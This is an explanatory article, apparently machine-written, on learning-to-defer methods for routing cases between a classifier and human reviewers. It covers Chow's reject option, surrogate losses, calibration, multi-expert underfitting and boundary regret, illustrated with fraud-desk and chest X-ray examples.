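# Deferring cases from AI to human reviewers: noise, limited capacity and tests with simulated experts

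## When a model hands a case to a person

A deferral policy is a rule for choosing, case by case, whether to accept a machine-learning model's answer or have a person decide instead. Banks and online platforms use these policies where a model can handle most cases but makes mistakes that a person might catch. Researchers study which cases should go to people, and to which people, given that people also make mistakes and have limited time.

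At a bank's fraud desk, a *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into categories (here "fraudulent" and "legitimate"), scores each application to open an account by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, a fraud-review dataset from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe a common routine in which the system scores a batch of applications, sends the highest-scoring fraction to randomly chosen human analysts, and accepts the rest automatically. The analyst who receives an application makes the final decision on it. Researchers call this analyst a *reviewer* or an *expert*, interchangeably. The *rejector* is the part of the system that chooses between the model and the analyst. Here it is just a cut-off on the score, but a more sophisticated rejector could also choose which analyst gets the case. The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that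 goes to people, so if 50 of 250 applications go to analysts, the rate is 20%.

Both the model and the analyst can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an honest applicant turned down, who may then have no bank account and no access to credit. A *false negative* is a fraud let through, and Feedzai's *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* points out that this can cost a victim their life savings. When Alves and colleagues set their classifier to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applications, it caught 57.9% of the frauds. Analysts who reviewed only the flagged applications could reverse wrongful refusals, but to catch any of the other 42% of frauds they would also have to review applications the model would have passed. The benchmark treats one missed fraud as about as bad as 19 wrongful refusals, a ratio derived from the classifier's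 cut-off rather than from any study of what victims or applicants actually lose.

### Deferral, advice and abstention

In deferral, the person decides the case and the model's answer isn't used. In advice, the person sees the model's output and then decides, as when a judge reads a risk score before ruling. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes advice as the reverse of deferral, because the person chooses whether to accept the classifier's output, whereas in deferral a trained rejector chooses whether to involve the person. Its example of deferral is content moderation, where an algorithm removes the easily detectable material and human moderators screen the rest. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark for advice, in which simulated users with different levels of expertise accept or override an AI recommendation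 in healthcare, cybersecurity and networked-device scenarios. This kind of benchmark is useful for studying when an override helps, but it isn't built to identify which cases needed a person.

In practice, organisations often mix the two. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that fraud analysts who receive a deferred case may also see the model's score and weigh it with the other information they have. If engineers train the classifier and the rejector together, the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep and become useless on the ones it hands over. That does no harm under pure deferral, but analysts who see the score get a worthless one on the cases they have to judge. It also leaves the bank exposed if the analysts are away and the model has to decide those cases itself.

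In plain abstention, a model declines a case without estimating whether a human reviewer would do better, though a person may well pick up the case afterwards. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that decline to answer when the risk of a mistake is too high. A model may decline because a case is ambiguous, either because the categories overlap in the available data or because the model is too simple to separate them. More training examples won't necessarily help with this. A model may also decline because a case looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke. Deferring based only on the model's own uncertainty is called *rejection learning*.

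Deciding which cases to hand over without considering the reviewer's accuracy can do harm. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under rejection learning, the model passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also hand over cases of another illness that the doctor is excellent at diagnosing, even when it is fairly confident itself. The paper uses the term *learning to defer* for training a system to predict or pass a case on while taking account of how accurate the person is likely to be.

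### From cheque readers to learning to defer

Abstention is by far the older idea. C. K. Chow's two founding papers, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), grew out of machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. The 1957 design had one channel for each possible character and an extra channel that rejected the input when the signal was too ambiguous. Each outcome was assigned a penalty. The penalty for misreading a character was normally much larger than for rejecting it, and it varied with the mistake. Chow remarked that taking a four for an asterisk might be less serious than taking it for a nine.

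The 1970 paper dealt with the exchange between errors and rejections. The best rule, Chow showed, is to reject whenever the most probable reading falls below a threshold. Raising that threshold removes errors, but seldom one for one, because the machine also throws out characters that it would have read correctly. The rejects went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". So there was already a person at the end of the line in 1970, but only as a fixed charge. Each rejection cost the same whatever the character and however well the inspector read it. (Histories differ on the starting date. Hendrickx and colleagues begin with 1970, while *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) goes back to 1957, which seems right given the rejection channel.)

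Later work changed how engineers obtained the rule before it changed how the rule accounted for the person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the joint training of a predictor and a deferral function in 2016. Their system still applied a constant penalty for declining to answer. Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the person's own error on the case in hand, and proved that their method reduces to rejection learning if that error is the same on every case. The older method therefore assumes a reviewer who is never wrong or is equally unreliable about everything, which describes few people.

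One experiment tested whether the change made a practical difference, using records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The "decision-maker" was a second neural network with access to an extra piece of information. For defendants below the average age, the experimenters deliberately flipped each of its answers with 30% probability, which made it less accurate overall than the model. Even so, the two together beat either one alone, but only when the model had learned to defer. Compared with rejection learning, the system trained to defer sent the decision-maker more of the older defendants, for whom its answers were still good, and fewer of the younger ones. It was also more accurate at every deferral rate.

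The experiment shows that a rejector can find where a reviewer is weak and avoid deferring those cases to them. The test was easy, though, because the experimenters had made the reviewer's weakness depend on a single feature, age, which the model could see. The experiment could not show whether a real judge's mistakes are so closely related to anything in the file.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis for problems with many categories, and others extended it from one reviewer to teams. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the model handing over cases is instead a large language model, and the reviewers are backlogged. The system learns as it runs from human feedback, which arrives late and only for the cases it deferred.

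### Why the tests use simulated reviewers

A desk that uses a deferral policy faces three practical difficulties. Human answers are noisy because analysts differ in skill, and the same analyst may decide two similar applications differently on different days. Records of those answers are sparse because a desk normally asks only one analyst about a deferred case and nobody about the cases the model keeps. Reviewers' time is also limited. In the online-shopping example of Leitão and colleagues, people review perhaps 5% of purchases.

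Much of the theory still leaves out some of this. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover missing human answers, changes in reviewers' behaviour or limits on their availability. In 2023, Alves and colleagues found no existing method to compare against that respected each analyst's individual workload limit.

Sparse records are a particular problem in testing. Suppose a new policy would send an application to analyst B, but the bank recorded only analyst A's decision. Without knowing what B would have decided, nobody can tell whether the policy chose well. Since a policy may send any case to any reviewer, a fair test needs an answer from every reviewer on every test case. The test data must also identify who gave each answer and include enough answers from each person to reveal a pattern.

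Training needs fewer human answers than testing. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) fits its model of the reviewers to records with one human answer per case, which is about what a working desk can supply. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites 2025 work by DeSalvo and colleagues that saves money by asking only some of the experts about each example. If the bank had assigned its cases at random, a tester could use single-answer records by keeping only the cases where the policy chose the analyst who had reviewed them, but with 50 equally busy analysts that would leave about one deferred case in 50. There would be no human answers for cases the model had kept.

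The direct solution is to have every analyst review every application, but with 50 analysts and 10,000 applications, that takes 500,000 decisions. Leitão and colleagues point out that if all *n* analysts review each deferred case in their daily work, the team's capacity falls by a factor of *n*, so ten analysts would get through only as many cases as one.

It is not surprising, then, that public data of this kind are rare. In 2023 Alves and colleagues knew of only two real-world public datasets suitable for training a system that assigns cases among several people:

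| Dataset | Cases | Reviewers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health | 4,374 images | 22 | Recorded for each image, with a reference answer from three other radiologists |
| Tweets marked for hate speech or offensive language | 1,471 tweets | 170 crowd workers | About 10 per tweet, or 87 per worker |

The tweets don't really meet the standard for testing, because a policy that can pick any of the 170 workers would usually pick one whose answer is missing. Also, 87 answers are not many for learning what a person is good at.

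The supply has improved a little since then. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) contains assessments of 324 historical cases by 227 professional radiologists. That is a lot of reviewers but few cases for training a rejector, which has to learn how accuracy varies from case to case.

Even researchers who start from real human answers tend to simulate their experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses a collection of small photographs that many people had labelled, but it pools those people into three groups and treats each group as one "expert", which answers with a label drawn at random from the group's labels. It then adds errors so that each expert is knowledgeable about only four of the ten categories, which leaves one category with no knowledgeable expert. The policy therefore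 has to discover a pattern of expertise that the experimenters created.

A *simulated expert* is a program that generates a reviewer's answers, with whatever pattern of errors the researcher chooses. Madras and colleagues said they used one because real decision data is hard to obtain. A program can easily produce an answer from every reviewer on every case. The researcher also knows where each reviewer is weak, and can check whether the policy found the weakness. Alves and colleagues generated 50 synthetic fraud analysts this way and used them to test policies in 300 scenarios with varying teams, workloads and absences. A bank would not allow such tests with its staff.

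But such a test only measures how a policy performs with reviewers who err the way the program does. Alves and colleagues complain that the simulated experts in earlier work were often simplistic and varied greatly between authors, which makes the published results hard to compare. They also say that a bank deploying such a system would still have to gather decisions from its real analysts to train it, and that researchers who can get suitable human answers should use those instead of simulated ones.

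## Choosing between the model and the reviewer

A fraud desk can decide which cases to defer by looking at the model alone, or by comparing the model with the reviewer. Under the *confidence rule*, which is Chow's, it defers a case when the model's probability of being right falls below a fixed threshold. Under the *comparative rule*, the desk defers when the reviewer's probability of being right on that case exceeds the model's. The rules can disagree in both directions:

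| | Model's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Confidence rule, threshold 0.80 | Comparative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 0.75 | 0.70 | Defer | Keep |
| Application B | 0.85 | 0.95 | Keep | Defer |

On 100 applications like A and 100 like B, the confidence rule leads to 45 errors on average (30 + 15) and the comparative rule to 30 (25 + 5). Changing the threshold wouldn't close the gap, because any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A. At best, the confidence rule defers everything and leads to 35 errors.

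For a reviewer who is 80% likely to be right on every case, the comparative rule is just a confidence rule with a threshold of 0.80. A fixed fee for each consultation also fits in easily. In the general rule that Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out, the desk defers only when the reviewer's expected error plus the fee is smaller than the model's expected error. If asking an analyst cost as much as 0.12 of an error, application B would stay with the model, because the analyst's advantage is only 0.10. (All of this treats every error as equally bad and reviewers' time as unlimited, which no bank would.)

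### Where the comparative rule comes from

Mozannar and Sontag derived the comparative rule from a loss that counts the mistakes of the whole system. Write *x* for the features of a case, *y* for its true category, *h*(*x*) for the classifier's answer and *m* for the reviewer's. The rejector *r*(*x*) equals 1 if the desk defers and 0 if it doesn't. The combined loss is then

L(h, r) = average of { (1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y) }

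where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Researchers call this a *0-1 loss*. On a case the model keeps, only the classifier's mistakes count, and on a deferred case only the reviewer's do.

To find the best rule, take all the cases with the same features *x*. If the desk keeps them, it should give the most probable category as the answer, and it will then be wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). If it defers them, it will be wrong with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). Deferring is therefore at least as good whenever

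P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

which is the comparative rule, with ties going to the reviewer. The loss is an average over cases, and so far nothing links the decision on one case to the decision on another, so making the best choice for each *x* separately also gives the lowest total. Researchers call the result the *Bayes-optimal* rejector, meaning that no rule with access only to *x* can do better. With several reviewers, the desk compares the model with whichever reviewer is most likely to be right on that case. The formulation has lasted: *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which deals with reviewers whose accuracy changes, uses the same loss and the same rule for a single reviewer.

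The reviewer's probability of being right depends on what the model can see, even if the reviewer can see more. An analyst who phones applicants may be right more often than any model that has only the form, and the rule accounts for this without any record of the calls. It needs to predict only how likely the analyst's answer is to be right, not what the answer will be.

### Training with a surrogate loss

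The derivation assumes that the desk knows the true probabilities. In practice, engineers have to train the classifier and the rejector on past cases, and they want the pair that makes the fewest errors. Training a neural network means making many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The error count can't serve as this loss because it provides no direction to follow. It usually stays the same after a small adjustment, since no decisions change, and it jumps when one does.

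Better search methods don't fully solve the problem. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied linear classifiers and rejectors, each of which divides the cases with a single straight cut. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Without a reviewer, an error-free linear classifier is easy to find when one exists. The paper gives an exact search method, but it only works on datasets of moderate size.

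Engineers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, an objective that is easier to optimise than the error count it replaces. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the Bayes-optimal classifier and rejector.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more category. The network produces a score for each real category and one for deferring, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive shares *q* that add up to 1. The system then takes the option with the largest share. On one past case, the loss is

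−log q(y) − 1(m = y) × log q(defer)

The term −log q(y) is the usual loss for training a classifier. It shrinks as the true category's share grows, and it applies to every case, including those the reviewer will decide. The term −log q(defer) applies only if the reviewer was right. So when an analyst misjudged an application, training raises the share of the true category and lowers the share for deferral. When the analyst was right, both terms apply, and the true category and deferral have to split the same total. How they split it depends on how often the analyst is right about similar cases.

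If *a* is the reviewer's probability of being right, the average loss is lowest when each category's share is P(category | x) / (1 + a) and the share for deferral is a / (1 + a). All the shares have the same denominator, so the largest always belongs to the option the comparative rule would choose, which makes the surrogate consistent. For application A, the model's preferred answer gets 0.75 / 1.70, or about 0.44, and deferral gets 0.41, so the model keeps the case. For application B, the figures are 0.44 and 0.49, so the case goes to the analyst.

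The weakness is that the probabilities can imply a reviewer accuracy above 100%. Engineers can recover the reviewer's accuracy by dividing q(defer) by 1 − q(defer), which for application B correctly gives 0.95. A perfect reviewer corresponds to a q(defer) of 0.5, but softmax allows higher values, and 0.6 would imply a reviewer who is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happens often. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test photographs.

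Their *one-vs-all* loss replaces the shared total with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category and one for whether the reviewer is right. If *s* is a score and φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), which is small when *s* is large and positive, the loss on one case is

φ(s(y)) + sum of φ(−s(k)) over the wrong categories k + 1(m = y) × φ(s(defer)) + 1(m ≠ y) × φ(−s(defer))

The term with s(y) raises the true category's score, and the sum lowers the scores of the other categories. The last two terms raise the deferral score when the reviewer was right and lower it when the reviewer was wrong. Each score converts separately into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

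This loss is also consistent, and its estimates are better calibrated. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a reviewer given a 70% chance of being right should be right in about 70 of 100 such cases. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 3.01 percentage points, against 7.58 for the softmax version, even after Verma and Nalisnick capped the softmax estimates at 100%. Accuracy was at least comparable. The drawback is that the probabilities of the categories need not add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or one category is much rarer than another, which is a concern for a fraud desk.

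Poor calibration does no harm if the better decision-maker still gets the larger number. It matters when a desk needs to know how much better the analyst is, for instance to decide which cases to review in the last hour of the day. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the poor calibration comes from a symmetric loss, which treats deferral as just another category, and not from softmax itself. An asymmetric softmax loss gives valid probabilities.

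### Training the classifier and rejector together or apart

Consistency is a guarantee about minimising over all possible functions, but real models can represent only some of them. A limited classifier will do badly on some cases, and ideally these are the ones that reviewers will handle anyway. This is the main argument for *joint training*, in which the classifier and rejector learn together. In separate training, which the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) calls "staged learning", engineers first train the classifier to be as accurate as possible on all cases. They then train a rejector, often with an *expertise model* that predicts whether the reviewer will be right.

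Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage of joint training with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line, and a reviewer who is always right on the larger group. A classifier trained alone has to fit one line to both groups and may separate neither. With joint training, the rejector can send the larger group to the reviewer, and the classifier can fit the smaller group well. In 200 trials on synthetic data of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average.

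Joint training beat separate training when the loss dropped the classification term entirely on cases the reviewer got right, but only matched it when the term had half or full weight. The consistency proof holds only at full weight, so it doesn't cover the version that performed best.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues designed a loss that builds the specialisation in:

−2 log( q(y) + 1(m = y) × q(defer) )

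If the reviewer is right, the system gets the same credit for answering correctly as for deferring, so the loss doesn't push the classifier to learn that case. The loss has a guarantee suited to limited models, called *realizable consistency*. If some classifier and rejector of the chosen kind together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. In a synthetic test where the best possible error was about 7.5%, this loss reached 17.8%, against 21.4% for the softmax surrogate. The exact search reached 11.2%, so a fair amount of the 17.8% came from the difficulty of training.

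Joint training can also help with real images. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) tested it on CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides for detecting cancer. In the group of slides with most of the human errors, the model's error rate fell from 29% to zero. But the overall loss fell by only 2%, because the model did worse on other slides.

The advantage of joint training should shrink as classifiers become more flexible. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds the extra error from separate training in the worst case. If *d* is the flexibility of the classifier and *e* that of the rejector (both measured as VC dimensions, a standard measure of how many patterns a kind of model can fit), then for well-chosen models the extra error lies between 1/(d + 1) and e/d. With *d* at 100 and *e* at 10, that is between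 about 1 and 10 percentage points. A very flexible classifier can do well on the cases it keeps without doing worse on the others. The reviewer may still be needed, because they might know things that aren't in the file, but there is less need to train the classifier around them.

The amount of data also matters, but the evidence is mixed on which method it favours. Separate training can use every past case to train the classifier, while the basic form of joint training can use only those with a human answer. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can favour separate training when human answers are scarce. When every case has a human answer, joint training can work with less data because it fits one network instead of two. In an experiment by Mozannar and Sontag with 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate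 training.

Joint training neglects the classifier's accuracy on the cases it hands to analysts, but the classifier has to decide those cases when the analysts are away. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* argues that this makes joint training unsuitable for real-world use. As an invented example, suppose analysts normally decide 50 of 250 applications. A jointly trained classifier is right on 90% of the 200 it keeps and would be right on 50% of the 50 it hands over, while for a separately trained one the figures are 88% and 70%. Joint training then gives four more correct decisions when the analysts are at work and six fewer when they are away, so it gives more correct decisions overall if they are away less than 40% of the time.

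So absence alone doesn't decide between joint and separate training. But a bank would probably care less about average results than about results on a day when half the team is ill and fraud surges. Since joint training also helps flexible classifiers least, separate training looks like the better default for a team with uncertain staffing. Joint training makes more sense for a simple model with dependable reviewers.

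Mozannar, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may do badly on deferred cases, so they also offer a compromise that adds some ordinary classification loss on every case. This version loses the guarantee of realizable consistency, and engineers have to tune the weight of the added loss and the deferral threshold on held-out data.

### Why more reviewers can make the classifier worse

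Adding a reviewer can never hurt under the optimal deferral rule, because the system can ignore the new reviewer, but it can hurt when the system is trained with the usual surrogate losses. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses to teams by adding one deferral option for each reviewer. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that these losses make the classifier *underfit*, meaning that it fails to learn patterns the data support.

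The cause is easiest to see in the softmax version. With one reviewer, each category's ideal share is its probability divided by 1 + a. With a team, the denominator is 1 plus the sum of all the reviewers' accuracies. If an application is 90% likely to be legitimate and 10% likely to be fraudulent, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the gap between the two categories' shares is 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44, with one reviewer. With 20 reviewers it is 0.8 / 17, or about 0.05. "Legitimate" still has the larger share, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily rank the two categories in the wrong order when the gap is this narrow.

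Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy called PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"). On each training case, it credits only the reviewer with the highest current score among those who were right. The denominator becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one reviewer is right, so it never exceeds 2. The table gives the whole system's error rate, as a percentage, with simulated specialists in dog breeds and with real people who labelled the MiceBone image set.

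| Test | Reviewers | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog specialists (simulated) | 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| Dog specialists (simulated) | 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |
| MiceBone (real people) | 2 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| MiceBone (real people) | 8 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 13.0 |

The damage is much smaller with the real reviewers, but there were fewer of them. Narasimhan and colleagues had already found underfitting with a single reviewer, but only when each deferral carried a fixed fee. They avoided it by training the classifier without the fee and adding the fee later, when fitting or applying the deferral rule. That fix doesn't help here, because the underfitting occurs even without a fee.

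*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* points out that when several reviewers are right, PiCCE's training lowers the scores of all but the one who gets the credit. A small early lead can therefore become permanent. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other reviewers also got right. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best reviewer for a case also adds the most to the chance that somebody on the team is right. That condition may fail if the best reviewer is mostly right when colleagues are right too.

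The same paper proposes a "decoupled" loss, which uses softmax for the categories alone and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each reviewer, so raising one reviewer's estimate does not lower those for the categories or the other reviewers. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped, the system was right 91.9% of the time, against 90.8% for a classifier with no experts. One-vs-all reached 88.0%, PiCCE 85.9% and the softmax surrogate 71.2%, all below the classifier alone. However, the experimenters chose the overlap to bring out the weakness of the older losses. With human answers to similar photographs, the decoupled loss led one-vs-all by less than one percentage point.

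Stronger guarantees don't necessarily lead to better results. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed realizable-consistent losses for teams and proved that one of them is also consistent in the ordinary sense. That loss depends only on the total share given to acceptable options, meaning the true category and every reviewer who was right. In the test with overlapping experts, the classifier trained with this loss was right on about 10% of the photographs, no better than guessing among ten categories. The guarantees describe what happens at the minimum of the loss, which training may never reach.

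With the decoupled loss, training the classifier and the reviewer estimates together or one after the other gives average accuracies within 0.1 percentage points if they use separate networks. Sharing a network adds a few tenths of a point. The classifier learns from every case, including those that reviewers will decide, so it remains usable when reviewers are away. But it doesn't specialise in the way that helped the straight-line classifier, so a desk with a very simple model might still do better with a loss that lets the model neglect some cases.

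## When a human opinion changes the decision

Even when an analyst knows something the model doesn't, that knowledge may not change what the bank should do. Suppose the model estimates a 3% chance of fraud, and the analyst lowers it to 1% after phoning the applicant. The estimate has improved, but the bank would have opened the account anyway. A review is worth paying for only if it might change the bank's action. Whether a review could do so depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank, which a simple comparison of accuracies leaves out.

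### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs c_FP, a missed fraud costs c_FN and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of fraud, refusing the application has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and accepting it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Refusing is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.50. If a false alarm costs 0.4 and a miss 0.6, it is 0.40, and if a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, it is 0.05. A bank can therefore be right to refuse an applicant who is probably honest. Elkan (2001) makes the same point about large credit card payments in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

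The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs $20 by annoying the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 0.40, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 0.04. An opinion that raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.45 would change the decision on the small payment but not on the large one, which the bank would refuse either way.

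### Boundary regret

Suppose the model puts the probability of fraud at 0.30, and the analyst's opinion will move it to 0.45 or 0.15 with equal chance. With a threshold of 0.50, the bank accepts the application whatever the analyst thinks, so the review is worth nothing. With costs of 0.4 for a false alarm and 0.6 for a miss, the threshold is 0.40, and one of the two opinions changes the decision:

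| Probability of fraud after the opinion | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of refusing | Loss from still accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0 |

The average loss from still accepting is 0.025, about 4% of the cost of a missed fraud. This is the value of the review, so the bank shouldn't ask for one if the analyst's time costs more.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) calls the loss in the last column *boundary regret*. It is the expected loss from keeping the model's action after a human opinion has made another action better. Its average over the possible opinions equals the value of consulting the person, and the proof takes three steps.

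1. The possible probabilities after the opinion average out to the probability before it. Here, (0.45 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. If they didn't, the bank could predict which way the analyst would move the estimate, and should already have moved it.
2. The expected cost of any fixed action changes in a straight line with the probability. The average cost of always accepting is therefore the same with or without the opinion: (0.27 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.18, which is also 0.30 × 0.6.
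3. The value of consulting is the cost of acting without the opinion minus the average cost of the best action with it: 0.18 − (0.22 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.025. By step 2, the 0.18 is also the average cost of always accepting. The value is therefore the average difference between still accepting and taking the best action, which is the average boundary regret.

The best action never has a higher loss than the model's action, so boundary regret is never negative. It is positive only when an opinion moves the probability across a threshold. A free opinion, properly used, can't do harm on average, but it has no value if the same action is best whatever the opinion is.

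The proof works for any finite number of actions, and Shah and colleagues checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. They acknowledge that the idea is older. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves a general version and gives an example with two possible situations and three actions, one of them safe. One action yields 3 in the first situation and 0 in the second, another yields 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second, and the safe action yields 2 in both. The safe action is best whenever the probability of the second situation is between 1/3 and 4/5, so information that only moves the probability within that range has no value. At a bank, the safe action might be to ask the applicant for more documents.

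Doctors have long applied the same reasoning to medical tests. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, describes a patient with typical angina, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that chance to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would treat at 76%, so the test wouldn't change their decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) also accounts for the risks of the test and sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between.

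All this assumes that the decision is a choice among a few distinct actions. If the task is instead to report a probability and the penalty is the squared error, every change in belief changes the best report. The analyst's opinion in the example would then be worth 0.0225 whatever the costs of fraud. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used a squared-error score on chest X-rays and found that radiologists' reports added information to all five models tested, and that the models added information to the reports. This is good evidence that the two sources hold complementary information, but it doesn't show how often that information would change a patient's treatment.

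### Consulting a reviewer without handing over the decision

Boundary regret treats the reviewer's opinion as evidence to combine with the model's estimate, whereas under pure deferral the reviewer's answer is final. Suppose the probability of fraud rises from 0.30 to 0.45 when the analyst says "fraud" and falls to 0.15 when the analyst says "legitimate". The analyst is then right 65% of the time, while accepting the application is right 70% of the time, so the comparative rule leaves the case with the model.

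If both errors cost 0.5, handing the decision to the less accurate analyst would raise the expected cost from 0.15 to 0.175. Asking for the analyst's opinion would do no harm, because the bank would accept the application whatever the analyst said. With costs of 0.4 and 0.6, following the analyst would reduce the expected cost from 0.18 to 0.155, because the analyst catches some of the more expensive errors.

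Combining the model's and the expert's answers can also be more accurate than any rule for choosing between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four categories in which the model receives one yes-or-no feature and the expert sees another. Each feature narrows the answer to two categories, so the model and the expert are each right half the time, and no deferral rule based on the model's feature can do better. A second model that receives both features is always right. If the expert can be consulted on only a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to choose those with the largest expected improvement.

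Even an expert with poor answers may be worth consulting if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Subtracting the bias makes the forecast useful. The paper's system learns such corrections while deciding which experts to consult. Its early, inaccurate corrections can make a good expert look worthless, so it stops consulting that expert and never learns a better correction. To counter this, the system allows for the correction error when it estimates each expert's value.

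These gains depend on combining the evidence properly, which people often fail to do. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight and overlook how much those predictions overlap with their own information. An analyst who reads the same form as the model might likewise count the same warning sign twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of information used optimally from what people gain from it in practice. Boundary regret measures the value under optimal use, so it is an upper limit on what a review can add.

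### A test with radiologists

Shah and colleagues first tested their estimates on simulated cases. In one set, the human signal greatly improved the predictions, but a safe action was always the best choice, so the method correctly gave every case a boundary regret of zero.

Shah and colleagues then used real answers from the reader study in Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), *CheXpert*, in which eight radiologists each read the same 500 chest X-rays. They chose five of these radiologists and five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. For each pair, they took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the "true" answer and counted a tie as no disease. The model's probability came from an existing image classifier. They used 30% of the images to calibrate it and about 350 for the evaluation. A logistic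 regression then estimated the probability of disease from the classifier's output and the radiologist's answer together. It was trained on different cases from the ones it scored.

The experiment compared three reward schemes. The first gave one point for any correct decision. The second gave five points for detecting disease and one for correctly clearing a healthy patient, and the third reversed those values. Within each pair, Shah and colleagues measured the rank correlation between boundary regret and how much the radiologist's answer improved the prediction. The last column covers the 10% of X-rays on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

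| Reward scheme | Threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation | Strong disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Detecting disease worth five times as much | 1/6 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 | 28.3% |
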